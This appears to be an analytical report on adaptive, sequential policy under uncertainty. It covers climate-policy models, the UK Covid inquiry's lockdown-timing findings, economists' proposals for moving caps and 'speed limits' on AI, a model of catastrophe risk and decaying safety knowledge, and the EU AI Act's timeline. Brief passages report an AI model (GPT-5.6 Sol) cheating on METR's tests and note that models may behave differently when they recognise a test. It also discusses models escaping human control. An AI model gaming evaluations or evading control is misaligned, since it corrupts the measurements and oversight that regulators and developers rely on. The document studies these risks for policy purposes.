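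The 1992 model assumes that the world learns the climate's sensitivity in ten years, but in reality it took much longer. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The UN's climate science panel gave the same range in 2013, and narrowed its likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C only in 2021.

Evidence can also be misleading for years. In the early 1980s, successive US scientific reviews lowered their estimates of how much of the ozone layer industrial chemicals would destroy. In 1985, British researchers reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. A government that had tied its policy to those reviews would have relaxed its controls just before the hole was reported.

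Worse, people may discover a threshold only by crossing it. An ice sheet's retreat could become unstoppable long before anyone can confirm it. If planners don't know where a threshold is, they can't set a trigger at a safe distance from it. They can look for indirect warning signs, or act early enough to be safe even if the pessimists are right. Acting that early gives up much of the saving that made waiting attractive.

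Parson and Karwat, in *Sequential climate change policy*, reviewed models of climate policy and found that most had only two decision points, with the uncertainty resolved by the second. In more general models, expecting to learn more can justify either a weaker or a stronger first step, depending on the details of the problem.

### March 2020

Baroness Hallett chairs the independent public inquiry into how the United Kingdom handled Covid-19. In November 2025 she published its findings on political decision-making, and her verdict was "too little, too late".

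According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the UK tested too few people and had poor surveillance, so ministers did not appreciate how far the virus had spread. The health department had also given misleading assurances, and many people believed that the country was well prepared. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and to isolate if they or someone in their household had symptoms. A mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March, and the Inquiry found that it should have come a week earlier.

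In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication, Hallett also called February "a lost month". By then scientists knew that the virus was spreading out of China and causing more serious illness there than official figures showed. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus could infect up to 80% of the population, but none of them had a plan for a lockdown or for how to end one.

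Her point about the milder measures is the most relevant to sequential adaptation. If the government had issued its advice of 16 March sooner, when there were fewer cases, there would have been time to see whether it worked. The lockdown might then have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. A modest first step was therefore reasonable in the pandemic too, but the government took it too late to wait for the result.

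By the autumn of 2020, testing had improved, scientists understood the virus better, and governments had ample warning of a second wave, but Hallett found that the UK government again acted too late and too weakly. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn, though all four nations were unprepared when a more contagious variant spread at the end of the year.

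### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known figure is that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000, or 48%. It comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They simulated how infection passes between people in each of seven English regions, and treated care homes separately. They fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital patients, test results and antibody surveys to estimate how fast the virus was spreading at each date.

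Knock and colleagues then reran the first wave with different lockdown dates. Locking down a week earlier cut deaths up to 1 July from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% interval from 15,900 to 38,400. That is 23,000 fewer deaths, with a range of about 10,000 to 33,000 if the 48,600 is treated as fixed. Locking down a week later would have raised deaths to an estimated 132,800. They also noted that an earlier lockdown could have produced a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures came earlier as well.

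*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, published by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation in February 2026, makes two criticisms of how the Inquiry used this result. The Inquiry overstated the figure's certainty by writing in its executive summary that modelling had "established" it. The model also moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 figure therefore estimates the effect of doing everything a week sooner, and can't be used to work out how much compulsion adds to advice.

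The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusions. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied that the word "established" was too definitive, but that the finding on timing was based on all of the evidence.

Knock and colleagues' model also has a technical weakness. It lets the trend in transmission change only at the dates of major policy changes, so its estimate of a policy's effect can include changes in behaviour that people had already begun on their own. If many people were staying at home before the order, issuing it earlier would have saved fewer lives than the model estimates.

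UnHerd (2025) goes much further, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut Covid deaths by just over 3% on average and a study that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. Those results should lower confidence in the 48% figure, but they are weak evidence about the effect of locking down a week earlier in England. Governments tend to impose lockdowns when outbreaks are severe, so comparisons between countries can make lockdowns look useless even where they helped.

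A scientist who gave evidence to the Inquiry makes a better objection in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*. He accepts that the Inquiry was right to report the majority view that the lockdown came a week late, but complains that hardly any witnesses discussed how to control the virus without one. This omission is serious because of the harm the lockdown did. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) cites a Bank of England estimate that the economic disruption was the UK's largest for some 300 years. Hallett also lists damage to children's education, delayed diagnoses and worse mental health.

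The case for acting earlier is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how many deaths it would have prevented. That case applies at least as much to testing, contact tracing and mild restrictions as to the lockdown.

### Why the data lagged behind the epidemic

People catch a virus days before they appear in any statistics. If the data are D days old and infections double every d days, the current number exceeds the number in the data by a factor of

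2^(D/d)

In *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) estimated from European data that cases doubled about every three days before restrictions, and that restrictions took about nine days to show up in case counts. Cases would double three times in those nine days, so an official relying on figures with that delay would see only about an eighth of the current number of new infections. British officials, meanwhile, assumed a doubling time of five to six days. The table shows how much an epidemic grows if restrictions have no effect.

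| Time that passes | Doubling every 6 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 14 days | 5 times | 25 times |
| 21 days | 11 times | 128 times |

Pellis and colleagues point out that the growth rate can still be estimated when the delay, or the share of missed cases, is constant. Officials could have corrected for the delay if they had known the right doubling time, but they used the wrong one, so their correction was far too small.

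HuffPost's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy* describes one result of the mistake. On 14 March the UK reported 10 deaths and Italy 285. If deaths doubled every six days, the UK would take 29 days to reach Italy's figure, which explains why ministers thought the UK was four weeks behind. If deaths doubled every three days, it would take about two weeks.

On 18 March 2020, the Chief Medical Officer sent the Prime Minister a paper on London, extracts of which were later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Covid patients already occupied just over 100 of the city's 800 intensive-care beds, and the paper estimated that the beds would be full in 15 days. The government's scientific advisers expected to understand the effect of the current measures in two to three weeks. Even if they were right, evidence that the measures had failed might arrive only after the beds were full.

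With a three-day doubling time, the beds would have been full in about nine days. New restrictions took roughly that long to affect case counts, and longer to affect intensive-care admissions. For a quantity that doubles every d days, the trigger level is the failure level divided by 2^(L/d), where L is the lead time in days. With L at nine and d at three, the trigger for 800 beds is 100 patients, a level London had already passed.

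This arithmetic shows how urgent the decision was, but it is a poor way to estimate deaths. Doubling every three days produces a fivefold rise in a week, whereas Knock and colleagues estimated that acting a week sooner would have roughly halved deaths. Pellis and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of hospital beds would delay a shortage by only three days.

### What carries over to AI

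Climate researchers could compare first steps because they understood the physics linking emissions to warming well enough to simulate many futures. Epidemiologists also knew in broad terms how infections lead to deaths. No comparable theory links an AI model's test scores to the harm it will do. Anyone who applies Robust Decision Making to AI policy must therefore make up much of the simulation model as well as the futures. The method can still show which assumptions a policy depends on, but its regret figures deserve little weight.

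Both earlier cases also had a quantity that everyone agreed to watch. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air to within a fraction of a percent, and even poor case counts showed the growth in infections. AI has many measures, but any of them can fail, as METR's time horizon nearly did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. AI models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, whereas measuring the sea level doesn't change it. An adaptive pathway for AI would need several triggers of different kinds, so that one bad measurement could not disable the plan.

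AI policymakers have some of the same chance to learn from repeated observation. Developers release new models every few months, but each is a new system and may fail in new ways. The UK had a second wave in which to apply the lessons of the first, and still did badly. It could also watch Italy, which was hit earlier. The closest equivalent in AI is probably a frontier developer's unreleased models, because what they do inside the company gives some idea of what everyone else will soon face. Outsiders can use that warning only if the company shares it.

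Of the problems in these two cases, delay applies best to AI. In March 2020, the advisers' two to three weeks of waiting for the results of restrictions amounted to five to seven doublings at the faster rate. If AI time horizons double every four months, a law that takes 24 months to make would span six doublings, so by this measure ordinary legislation is about as slow as that wait. By contrast, carbon dioxide in the air rose by only about 5% over the ten years in the 1992 study, which is a large part of why a modest start cost so little.

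Infections lead to deaths at a fairly predictable rate, but a longer time horizon may or may not lead to harm. The pandemic is a better guide than climate policy to harms that a few users can cause, such as cyberattacks. For harms that depend on wide adoption, starting with a small policy and revising it after a few years is much easier to defend.

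## Economists' proposal: a cap on AI that moves with the evidence

The climate and pandemic models estimate the harm from responding late. Economists have also studied the value of being able to decide later, and several have recently applied that work to AI. Some of them propose that regulators set a hard limit on how far, or how fast, developers may scale up a technology and adjust that limit as they learn, rather than fix a rule early or wait without one.

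### What the chance to learn is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed decisions that destroy something for good, such as building on unspoilt land. They showed that comparing average costs and benefits overstates the value of such projects when better information is coming, because going ahead gives up the chance to use it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea for business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). As Tewari (2026) summarises the lesson in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a firm facing an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should generally want more than a positive expected profit before it commits.

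Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a technology over two periods. The technology has a 0.8 probability of producing a benefit of 10 per period and a 0.2 probability of producing a harm of 30 per period. Everyone learns which it is between the two periods.

If the government allows the technology now and can never withdraw it, the expected value is

2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4.

If it holds the technology back for one period and then allows it only if it proves beneficial, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is worth twice as much as allowing the technology now, even though the technology looks worthwhile on today's evidence. With no chance to learn, waiting would be worth only 2, so the option value is 6.

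The result depends on what the government can undo:

| What the government cannot undo | Allow now | Hold back now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 |
| Allowing the technology | 4 | 8 |
| Holding it back | 10 | 0 |
| Either choice | 4 | 0 |

Holding back is better only in the second row. Option value can also favour allowing the technology. If the harm were 50 instead of 30, the technology would lose 2 per period on average, and a simple comparison would favour a ban. But if the ban were permanent and the technology could be withdrawn, allowing it for one period and then deciding would be worth 6, against 0 for the ban. Option value favours whichever choice the government can still correct, which may be the one that looks riskier.

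### The argument for not passing AI bills

Rinehart (2025) applied this theory to legislation in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Legislators hold what he calls a regulatory real option, meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. A new law should therefore do enough good to make up for the flexibility lost by passing it.

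Rinehart's strongest point is that existing rules still govern AI while legislators wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and case law on discrimination. When a lender's software discriminates, for example, courts and agencies can already order a remedy. Harms like that mostly belong in the first row of the table, where it is better to allow the technology and correct it later. Rinehart also concedes that companies face legal uncertainty while the legislature keeps its options open, which is one reason large companies often ask for a federal statute.

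This reasoning is weakest where it assumes that the option to act later stays available. A financial option has an expiry date in the contract, but nobody knows when a legislature will lose its option to act. That can happen in a day, when an open-weight model is released, or over years, as dependence grows. Tewari cites three conditions that management scholars set for calling a sequence of decisions a real option: a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a real decision at the end. The first two are in doubt for some AI harms. The third may not hold either. In the autumn of 2020, the UK government had every power it needed and still acted late.

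In the example, let q again be the chance that a late response is still in time. Passing no law now is worth 4 + 6q and a restriction that legislators can repeal is worth 8, so passing no law is better only if q is above two-thirds. It is always better than a restriction that nobody could ever repeal, which is worth 0. Rinehart's conclusion therefore holds if late responses usually work, or if bad laws are very hard to remove.

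Many AI bills also restrict much less than the example does. A reporting requirement gives up few of the technology's benefits, and it can raise q by making evidence available sooner. Rinehart comes close to this position when he says of existential risks that "detection is more important than prevention". But detection requires evidence, and much of it is inside companies. He also replies that speculative risks are a matter for federal law and not for the states, but this concerns who should legislate and doesn't show that there is time to wait.

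### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

So far the example has assumed that people learn the truth whatever the government does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. People learn by doing when they develop a technology further or give it to more users, and by waiting when they find out more as time passes, without scaling it up. Learning by doing risks spreading something harmful that nobody can take back, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

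If all learning comes from doing, the government learns nothing by holding the technology back in the first period, and waiting is worth 2. Allowing the technology irreversibly is worth 4, which makes it the better choice and reverses the advice in the second row of the table.

The government does better than with either option if it allows a tenth of full scale in the first period and this is enough to reveal whether the technology is beneficial. The trial yields 0.2 on average. The government then goes to full scale if the technology is beneficial, which adds 8, and cannot undo a tenth of the harm if it is not, which subtracts 0.6. The total is 7.6, nearly as good as learning this without a trial.

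The same distinction separates two other models. In an earlier draft of their work, Koh and Sanguanmoo explain that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study learning that is public and does not depend on what firms or regulators do. Slow adoption is then attractive because society gives up some early gains but continues to learn. Joshua Gans added learning that happens only if people adopt the technology. This weakens the case for delay, which now postpones the evidence as well as the gains.

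Gans also considers liability, under which a firm pays for harm after it occurs. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) object in *Robust Technology Regulation* that a regulator can base payments on the harm only once the technology has gone far enough to reveal it. That is too late if society can't reverse the harm.

Both kinds of learning occur with AI. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating simply by running it on test tasks, while some effects on work or education show up only after millions of people have used a system for a year or more. A trial therefore has to be large enough and long enough to reveal the harm in question. Tewari finds the same limit on pilots inside companies. Greater uncertainty makes a pilot more valuable, but running one is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

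### A limit on scale

*Robust Technology Regulation* models a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. A firm chooses the technology's level, which could stand for the amount of research or the number of users, and can never lower it afterwards. Society gains from a higher level if the technology is beneficial and loses if it is harmful.

The firm wants to go further than society would at the same level of confidence, because it may escape part of the harm, keep an outsized share of the gains, or be racing competitors. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator does not know how much more the firm knows.

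Here is an invented case. Taking the technology to level l is worth l to society if it is beneficial and costs l² if it is harmful. The firm feels only half of that cost. If μ is the probability that the technology is beneficial, the best levels without further learning are

society: l = μ / [2(1 − μ)]

firm: l = μ / (1 − μ).

At a probability of 80%, society would stop at 2 and the firm at 4. At 90% the figures are 4.5 and 9.

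Koh and Sanguanmoo propose to let the firm do as it likes up to a limit and forbid it to go further. The limit is the level at which the regulator would stop if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. In the invented case it starts at about 2. Good news that raises the regulator's confidence to 90% moves it to 4.5. Bad news that lowers confidence to 60% would call for 0.75, but a firm already at 2 can't go back, so it just has to stop. (The exact limit also allows for what the regulator expects to learn by going further.)

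They call the policy robust because it gives the best worst-case guarantee. For every possible policy, they consider the least favourable combination of what the firm might learn and what it might want, and they look for the policy whose worst case is best. Three observations give the answer:

- The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy can then beat direct control by the regulator, so no guarantee can be higher than that.
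- A firm that stops before the limit has privately seen something discouraging. Since it is keener on risk than society, society would want to stop as well if it had the same information. The early stop can only help.
- A firm that goes all the way to the limit produces the same outcome as direct control.

The regulator therefore does at least as well, on average, as it could by running the technology itself.

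A tax cannot offer the same guarantee, because of what the economists call weak optimism. If a harmful technology had a 56% chance of causing a visible accident by now, the absence of an accident raises the chance that the technology is beneficial from 80% to 90%. In the invented case, the firm would then move from 4 to 9, while society with the same evidence would stop at 4.5. A tax that was right for the original level of confidence is now too low. The shortfall gets worse the more the potential harm outgrows the potential gain as the technology scales, and without a hard limit, the worst-case loss is unbounded.

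Weak optimism is a serious problem for the common argument that companies can make AI safe by releasing it gradually and learning from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making this argument, and reply that a little learning can leave society worse off than none. When the feared harm is rare and enormous, a period without disasters is only modest evidence of safety, but it may be enough to persuade a keen developer to go ahead. The drawback of their proposed limit is that it also stops firms whose private evidence is truly good, because the regulator can't tell them apart from the weakly optimistic ones.

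Versions of this policy already exist. Drug companies test a new medicine on a growing number of people and must satisfy the regulator before each expansion. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had set up regulatory sandboxes, in which financial firms could try new products within limits on time, customers or deposits. Some of these worked badly, and the legal scholar Hilary Allen found that regulators had become cheerleaders for the firms they had selected. In the model, a firm reacts less to bad news if the regulator rewards it for pressing on, which could explain why these sandboxes worked badly.

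"Robust" covers less here than it did earlier. The guarantee covers what the firm might know and want, but not disagreement about the danger itself, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm and the regulator start from the same probability of harm. If the regulator starts at 99% and the truth is nearer 80%, it will set the limit far too high and the theorem will not help. They say their results concern the form of regulation, not its strictness. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could therefore agree on a moving limit and still disagree just as much about how strict it should be.

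### A limit on speed

If some harms take a year to appear whatever the scale, a limit on scale alone would let a firm jump to the limit on the first day, without waiting to learn about them. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo add time to the model and set a new limit for each period. The firm might be allowed 10 units this year and 50 next year, with the second figure depending on what the regulator sees in the meantime. This works as a speed limit because it restricts how much the firm can add from one period to the next.

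The two kinds of learning may interact. A side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for a long time, and a later finding can change how an earlier test should be interpreted. The economists allow for both possibilities and show that a limit for each period still gives the best worst-case guarantee.

The argument resembles the earlier one, but the firm now has another reason to go slowly, because it may expect to learn something next period and want to keep the technology small until then. Going slower than the limit gives up some gains if the technology is beneficial, but avoids harm if the news is bad. The economists prove that when this caution is worthwhile for a firm, it is also worthwhile for society, so the regulator has no reason to make the firm move faster.

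Speed limits are also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would not later want to replace them. A regulator might want to replace a policy if, for example, a firm had held back in the hope of getting easier rules. In the 2024 model, a firm gains nothing by stalling, because the regulator takes an early stop as a sign that the technology has gone far enough. In the 2026 model, the speed limit is the only policy that is both robust and time-consistent when the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

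Time consistency is a useful property for a promise about AI, but it requires only that no replacement policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. A regulator under pressure from an industry or a new president may still abandon a time-consistent policy.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling taught people a great deal. They add that policy action may still not be warranted. Their theorem can't settle whether it is, because a confident regulator may set the speed limit so high that no firm ever reaches it.

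### When safety knowledge wears out

A slower pace also gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention this as an extension. Gan (2026) builds a model around it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, in response to this year's proposals to slow frontier development.

In Gan's model, a developer divides its growing computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Capability, F, runs from 0, when an AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when an AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers in which the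 median probability is 5 to 10%, though the questions differ.

The monthly danger is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in operation, and k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of moving to a stronger one, where Ḟ is the monthly gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. In the fullest version of the model, that stock changes each month by

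Ṡ = σ(F) × y(s) − d × Ḟ × S.

- **S** is measured by the protection it gives. Every extra 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the danger.
- **σ(F)** is what a month of safety research adds at capability F, if the developer spends its usual 5% of computing power on it. In the scenario this is 0.086, enough to remove 8.3% of later danger.
- **y(s)** adjusts that amount for the share of computing power, s, that goes to safety. It is 1 at the usual share and only about 2.7 when everything goes to safety, because returns diminish.
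- **d × Ḟ × S** is the knowledge that becomes useless as models change. The loss is larger when capability rises faster, when there is more knowledge to lose, and when old findings carry over badly (a high d). Nothing is lost while capability stands still.

With d at 0.69, half of the knowledge survives each unit of capability gain. Suppose a developer has S = 1.39, which cuts the danger to a quarter, and does no more safety research. One unit later, S is 0.69 and the danger is cut only to a half. A better-protected developer that starts with S = 2.77 goes from a sixteenth to a quarter, so its danger quadruples even before counting the greater danger of the stronger model.

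The equation also contains a speed limit of its own. The stock holds steady only if new knowledge replaces what is lost, which requires

Ḟ = σ(F) × y(s) / (d × S).

To keep the danger cut to a quarter with the usual research effort, capability can rise by at most about 0.09 a month, so covering the whole range would take at least 11 months. In Gan's full-speed scenario, capability covers the upper half of the range in the last three months, rising by about 0.17 a month. At that rate, the knowledge needed to keep the danger cut to a quarter would become outdated faster than researchers could replace it, just when models were becoming most dangerous.

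### Learning first or learning later

If knowledge fades, it may be better to develop stronger models first and study those. Gan derives an exact condition for choosing between an earlier and a later pause of the same length. The condition is easiest to follow with only two stages of development.

Let a be the total danger in the first stage and b the total danger in the second, before the pause adds any knowledge. The pause adds z of knowledge, of which an early pause carries a fraction r into the second stage. E₁ and E₂ are the dangers of standing still during an early and a late pause. Learning first is better when

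b × (e^(−rz) − e^(−z)) < a × (1 − e^(−z)) + E₂ − E₁.

The left side is the extra protection that more recent knowledge gives in the second stage. The right side is the protection lost in the first stage if the developer waits, plus the extra danger of pausing with a stronger model in operation.

If all knowledge survives, r is 1 and the left side is zero. Learning first is then better unless pausing early is much more dangerous than pausing late, which is unlikely. If half the knowledge survives and the pause is long enough to cut danger to a quarter, learning first is better when b < 3a + 4(E₂ − E₁). If we ignore the danger during the pause, learning later is better only if the second stage is more than three times as dangerous as the first. If research on the stronger models is also three times as productive, that threshold drops to about one and a half times.

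Gan calculates the best time for a 12-month pause in the full scenario, where the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
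| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Perfect timing improves the result by at most three percentage points, while whether the knowledge lasts changes it by about 15. In this scenario, a regulator would gain more from safety methods that carry over to new models than from a better-timed pause.

Waiting too long is worse than starting too early. If safety research continues at its usual level and its findings last, a short pause reduces risk when it starts before month 15.9. A later pause increases risk, because a dangerous model is already running and little development remains to protect. If safety research achieves nothing, a long slowdown adds danger. In that case, one rule Gan tests, which holds capability research to 7.7% of computing power, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's two models,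 society can always limit its exposure by keeping the technology small, but Gan's developer already has a model that could escape control, and going slowly keeps it running longer.

### Promising both safety and speed

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a limit on how long each advance is delayed. The second promise is needed because rivals could catch up during a long delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to do so.

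In the scenario, the ceiling is about 4.8% a month for three companies together. The final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety knowledge, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17. Researchers have 30 months, which includes 18 at full speed and the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both promises.

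The best policy Gan constructs requires productivity of at least 69%. The developer spends a year working only on safety, then follows its original development path. By then its total computing power has quadrupled, so that path takes an eighth of the total instead of half. At the minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. A regulator with good evidence that productivity is no lower than the scenario assumes could choose a policy under which customers lose only 4.1%.

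These results assume that all safety knowledge survives. If half is lost, the same policy needs research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. The ceiling also allows a high total risk. A 4.8% monthly risk of catastrophe compounds to 77% over 30 months, slightly more than at full speed. The policies in the paper do far better only because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time. A proposal for a monthly cap should therefore also cap the total risk.

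Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the percentages should carry little weight. The model is most useful for identifying what to measure.

### What the regulator would have to do

All three papers assume the regulator has abilities that no government now has. The first is the ability to measure what it is limiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the regulator can observe a technology's scale directly, but AI has no single measure of scale. A developer can increase computing power, the number of users or the freedom it gives its agents, and an unreleased model may have no outside users. A cap on danger would be even harder to apply, because someone would have to estimate the monthly probability of catastrophe. When METR scored one model in three ways, the results differed by a factor of 24, and an assessor with errors that large could hardly tell a 1% monthly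 risk from a 10% one.

Computing power is easier to observe. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect large amounts of it and distinguish training from serving customers, though safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. But a fixed division of computing power sets only when advances arrive, so the danger could turn out higher or lower than expected. A ceiling fixes the danger instead, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly safety research progresses. If that research were half as productive as assumed, Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months instead of 12.

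The limit must also bind every developer that could cause the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single firm and treat a race as one reason it is willing to take risks. A foreign developer outside the limit could impose the same harm on society, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Gan represents the rival only by the maximum delay, so the model can't show whether the rival would also slow down or would speed up instead.

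The third requirement is updating in time, and a cap has an advantage here. A slow government leaves the public unprotected under ordinary legislation, but under a cap that stays fixed until the regulator raises it, delay holds back developers and the public loses benefits instead. If developers would otherwise double the capped quantity every four months and the regulator reviews the cap once a year, they will be at one-eighth of their unrestricted level just before each review. That could be a very large loss if the technology is beneficial, and it would create strong pressure to raise the cap without evidence. The advantage also applies only to raising the cap, because lowering it does nothing about a level the firm has already reached.

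A cap of this kind would give developers a reason to share evidence about their models. At present a developer has little reason to publish any while its competitors stay silent. If it could expand only after convincing the regulator, withholding evidence would cost it money. It would still prefer to share only favorable results, so the regulator would have to choose the tests beforehand and require the developer to report every result, as drug regulators try to do with clinical trials.

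## The EU AI Act: an early law, later revised

A regulator can adjust a limit on AI only if a law has already given it the power to set one. The European Union has gone furthest towards granting such powers in advance. Its AI Act is the broadest early commitment by any large jurisdiction, though it does not cap AI development. The EU has already had to revise the Act.

### From proposal to enforcement

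The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product-safety law. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and put detailed duties on high-risk systems. These are systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

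OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act. Member states had already discussed general-purpose AI, but negotiators did not settle the current chapter on models until December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the original timetable had every rule applying by 2 August 2027.

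Independent experts then drafted a Code of Practice for the companies that make these models, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes it as a voluntary way to show compliance, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code.

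In July 2026 the EU passed its first amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. They postponed those duties by 16 months, or by 12 months for systems built into products. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

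The table counts months from the event that led to each rule.

| Part of the Act | Starting point | Applies from | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First banned practices | Proposal, April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025 | 32 months |
| Power to enforce those duties | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2026 | 44 months |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 months (originally 63) |
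| High-risk systems inside products | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 months (originally 75) |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Grok investigation, January 2026 | December 2026 | 10 to 11 months |

Most of these figures include the time spent on lawmaking. The first bans took effect 8 months after the Act was adopted in June 2024, the duties on models after 14 months, and enforcement of those duties after 26. Some high-risk duties will take effect after 42 months and others after 50.

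The rules the Commission designed first will therefore be the last to take effect, while the EU is already enforcing the rules on models, which were added late. Even those were slow, taking 44 months, or nearly seven doublings of the time horizon at METR's long-run rate.

The last row is the exception. The Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026, after sexualised fake images linked to its AI tool Grok appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If that scandal prompted the ban, the EU went from a visible harm to a binding rule in less than a year. But a bill to amend the Act was already in progress, and few politicians wanted to defend software that makes such images.

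### What the EU can change quickly

The Commission can revise its guidance at any time. Revising the Code of Practice takes longer because outside experts and companies help draft it. The first version took about nine months and came out ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

The Commission can also amend the list of high-risk uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. Under the Act, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations are presumed to pose systemic risk, so their providers have extra safety duties. The Commission can change this threshold by the same procedure, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

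Changing the Act's scope, definitions, list of banned practices or starting dates requires a full legislative procedure. The most important choice fixed in this way is that the duties fall on whoever places a model on the EU market. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

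The definition of a serious incident is also fixed. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI agent breaks into a company's server and copies a few files, that may or may not qualify.

The Act has been easier to amend than many people expected. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*, written before the Omnibus, predicted that it would be difficult to change. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so the procedure took about eight months. That is fast for a legislature, but these amendments gave companies a delay they wanted, and a costly new duty on the same companies would probably take longer to pass.

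### When a modified model counts as a new one

Companies often adapt each other's models, and whoever makes a new model takes on the duties of its provider. The Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, the finished products, but has no equivalent test for models. The Commission supplied one in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

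Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so that the line for other companies is 2 × 10²⁵. Four companies then build on the model:

| Company | What it does | Further training | New model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software firm | Adapts the model to patient records | 10²² operations | No |
| Rival developer | Retrains it heavily | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes, with the systemic-risk duties |
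| Original developer | Trains it further to act as an agent | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | No |
| Automation firm | Links a thousand copies into a team with internet access | None | No |

The guidelines treat the original developer differently from its rival because they count everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The original developer must keep its risk assessment up to date, but its later work does not count as a new model.

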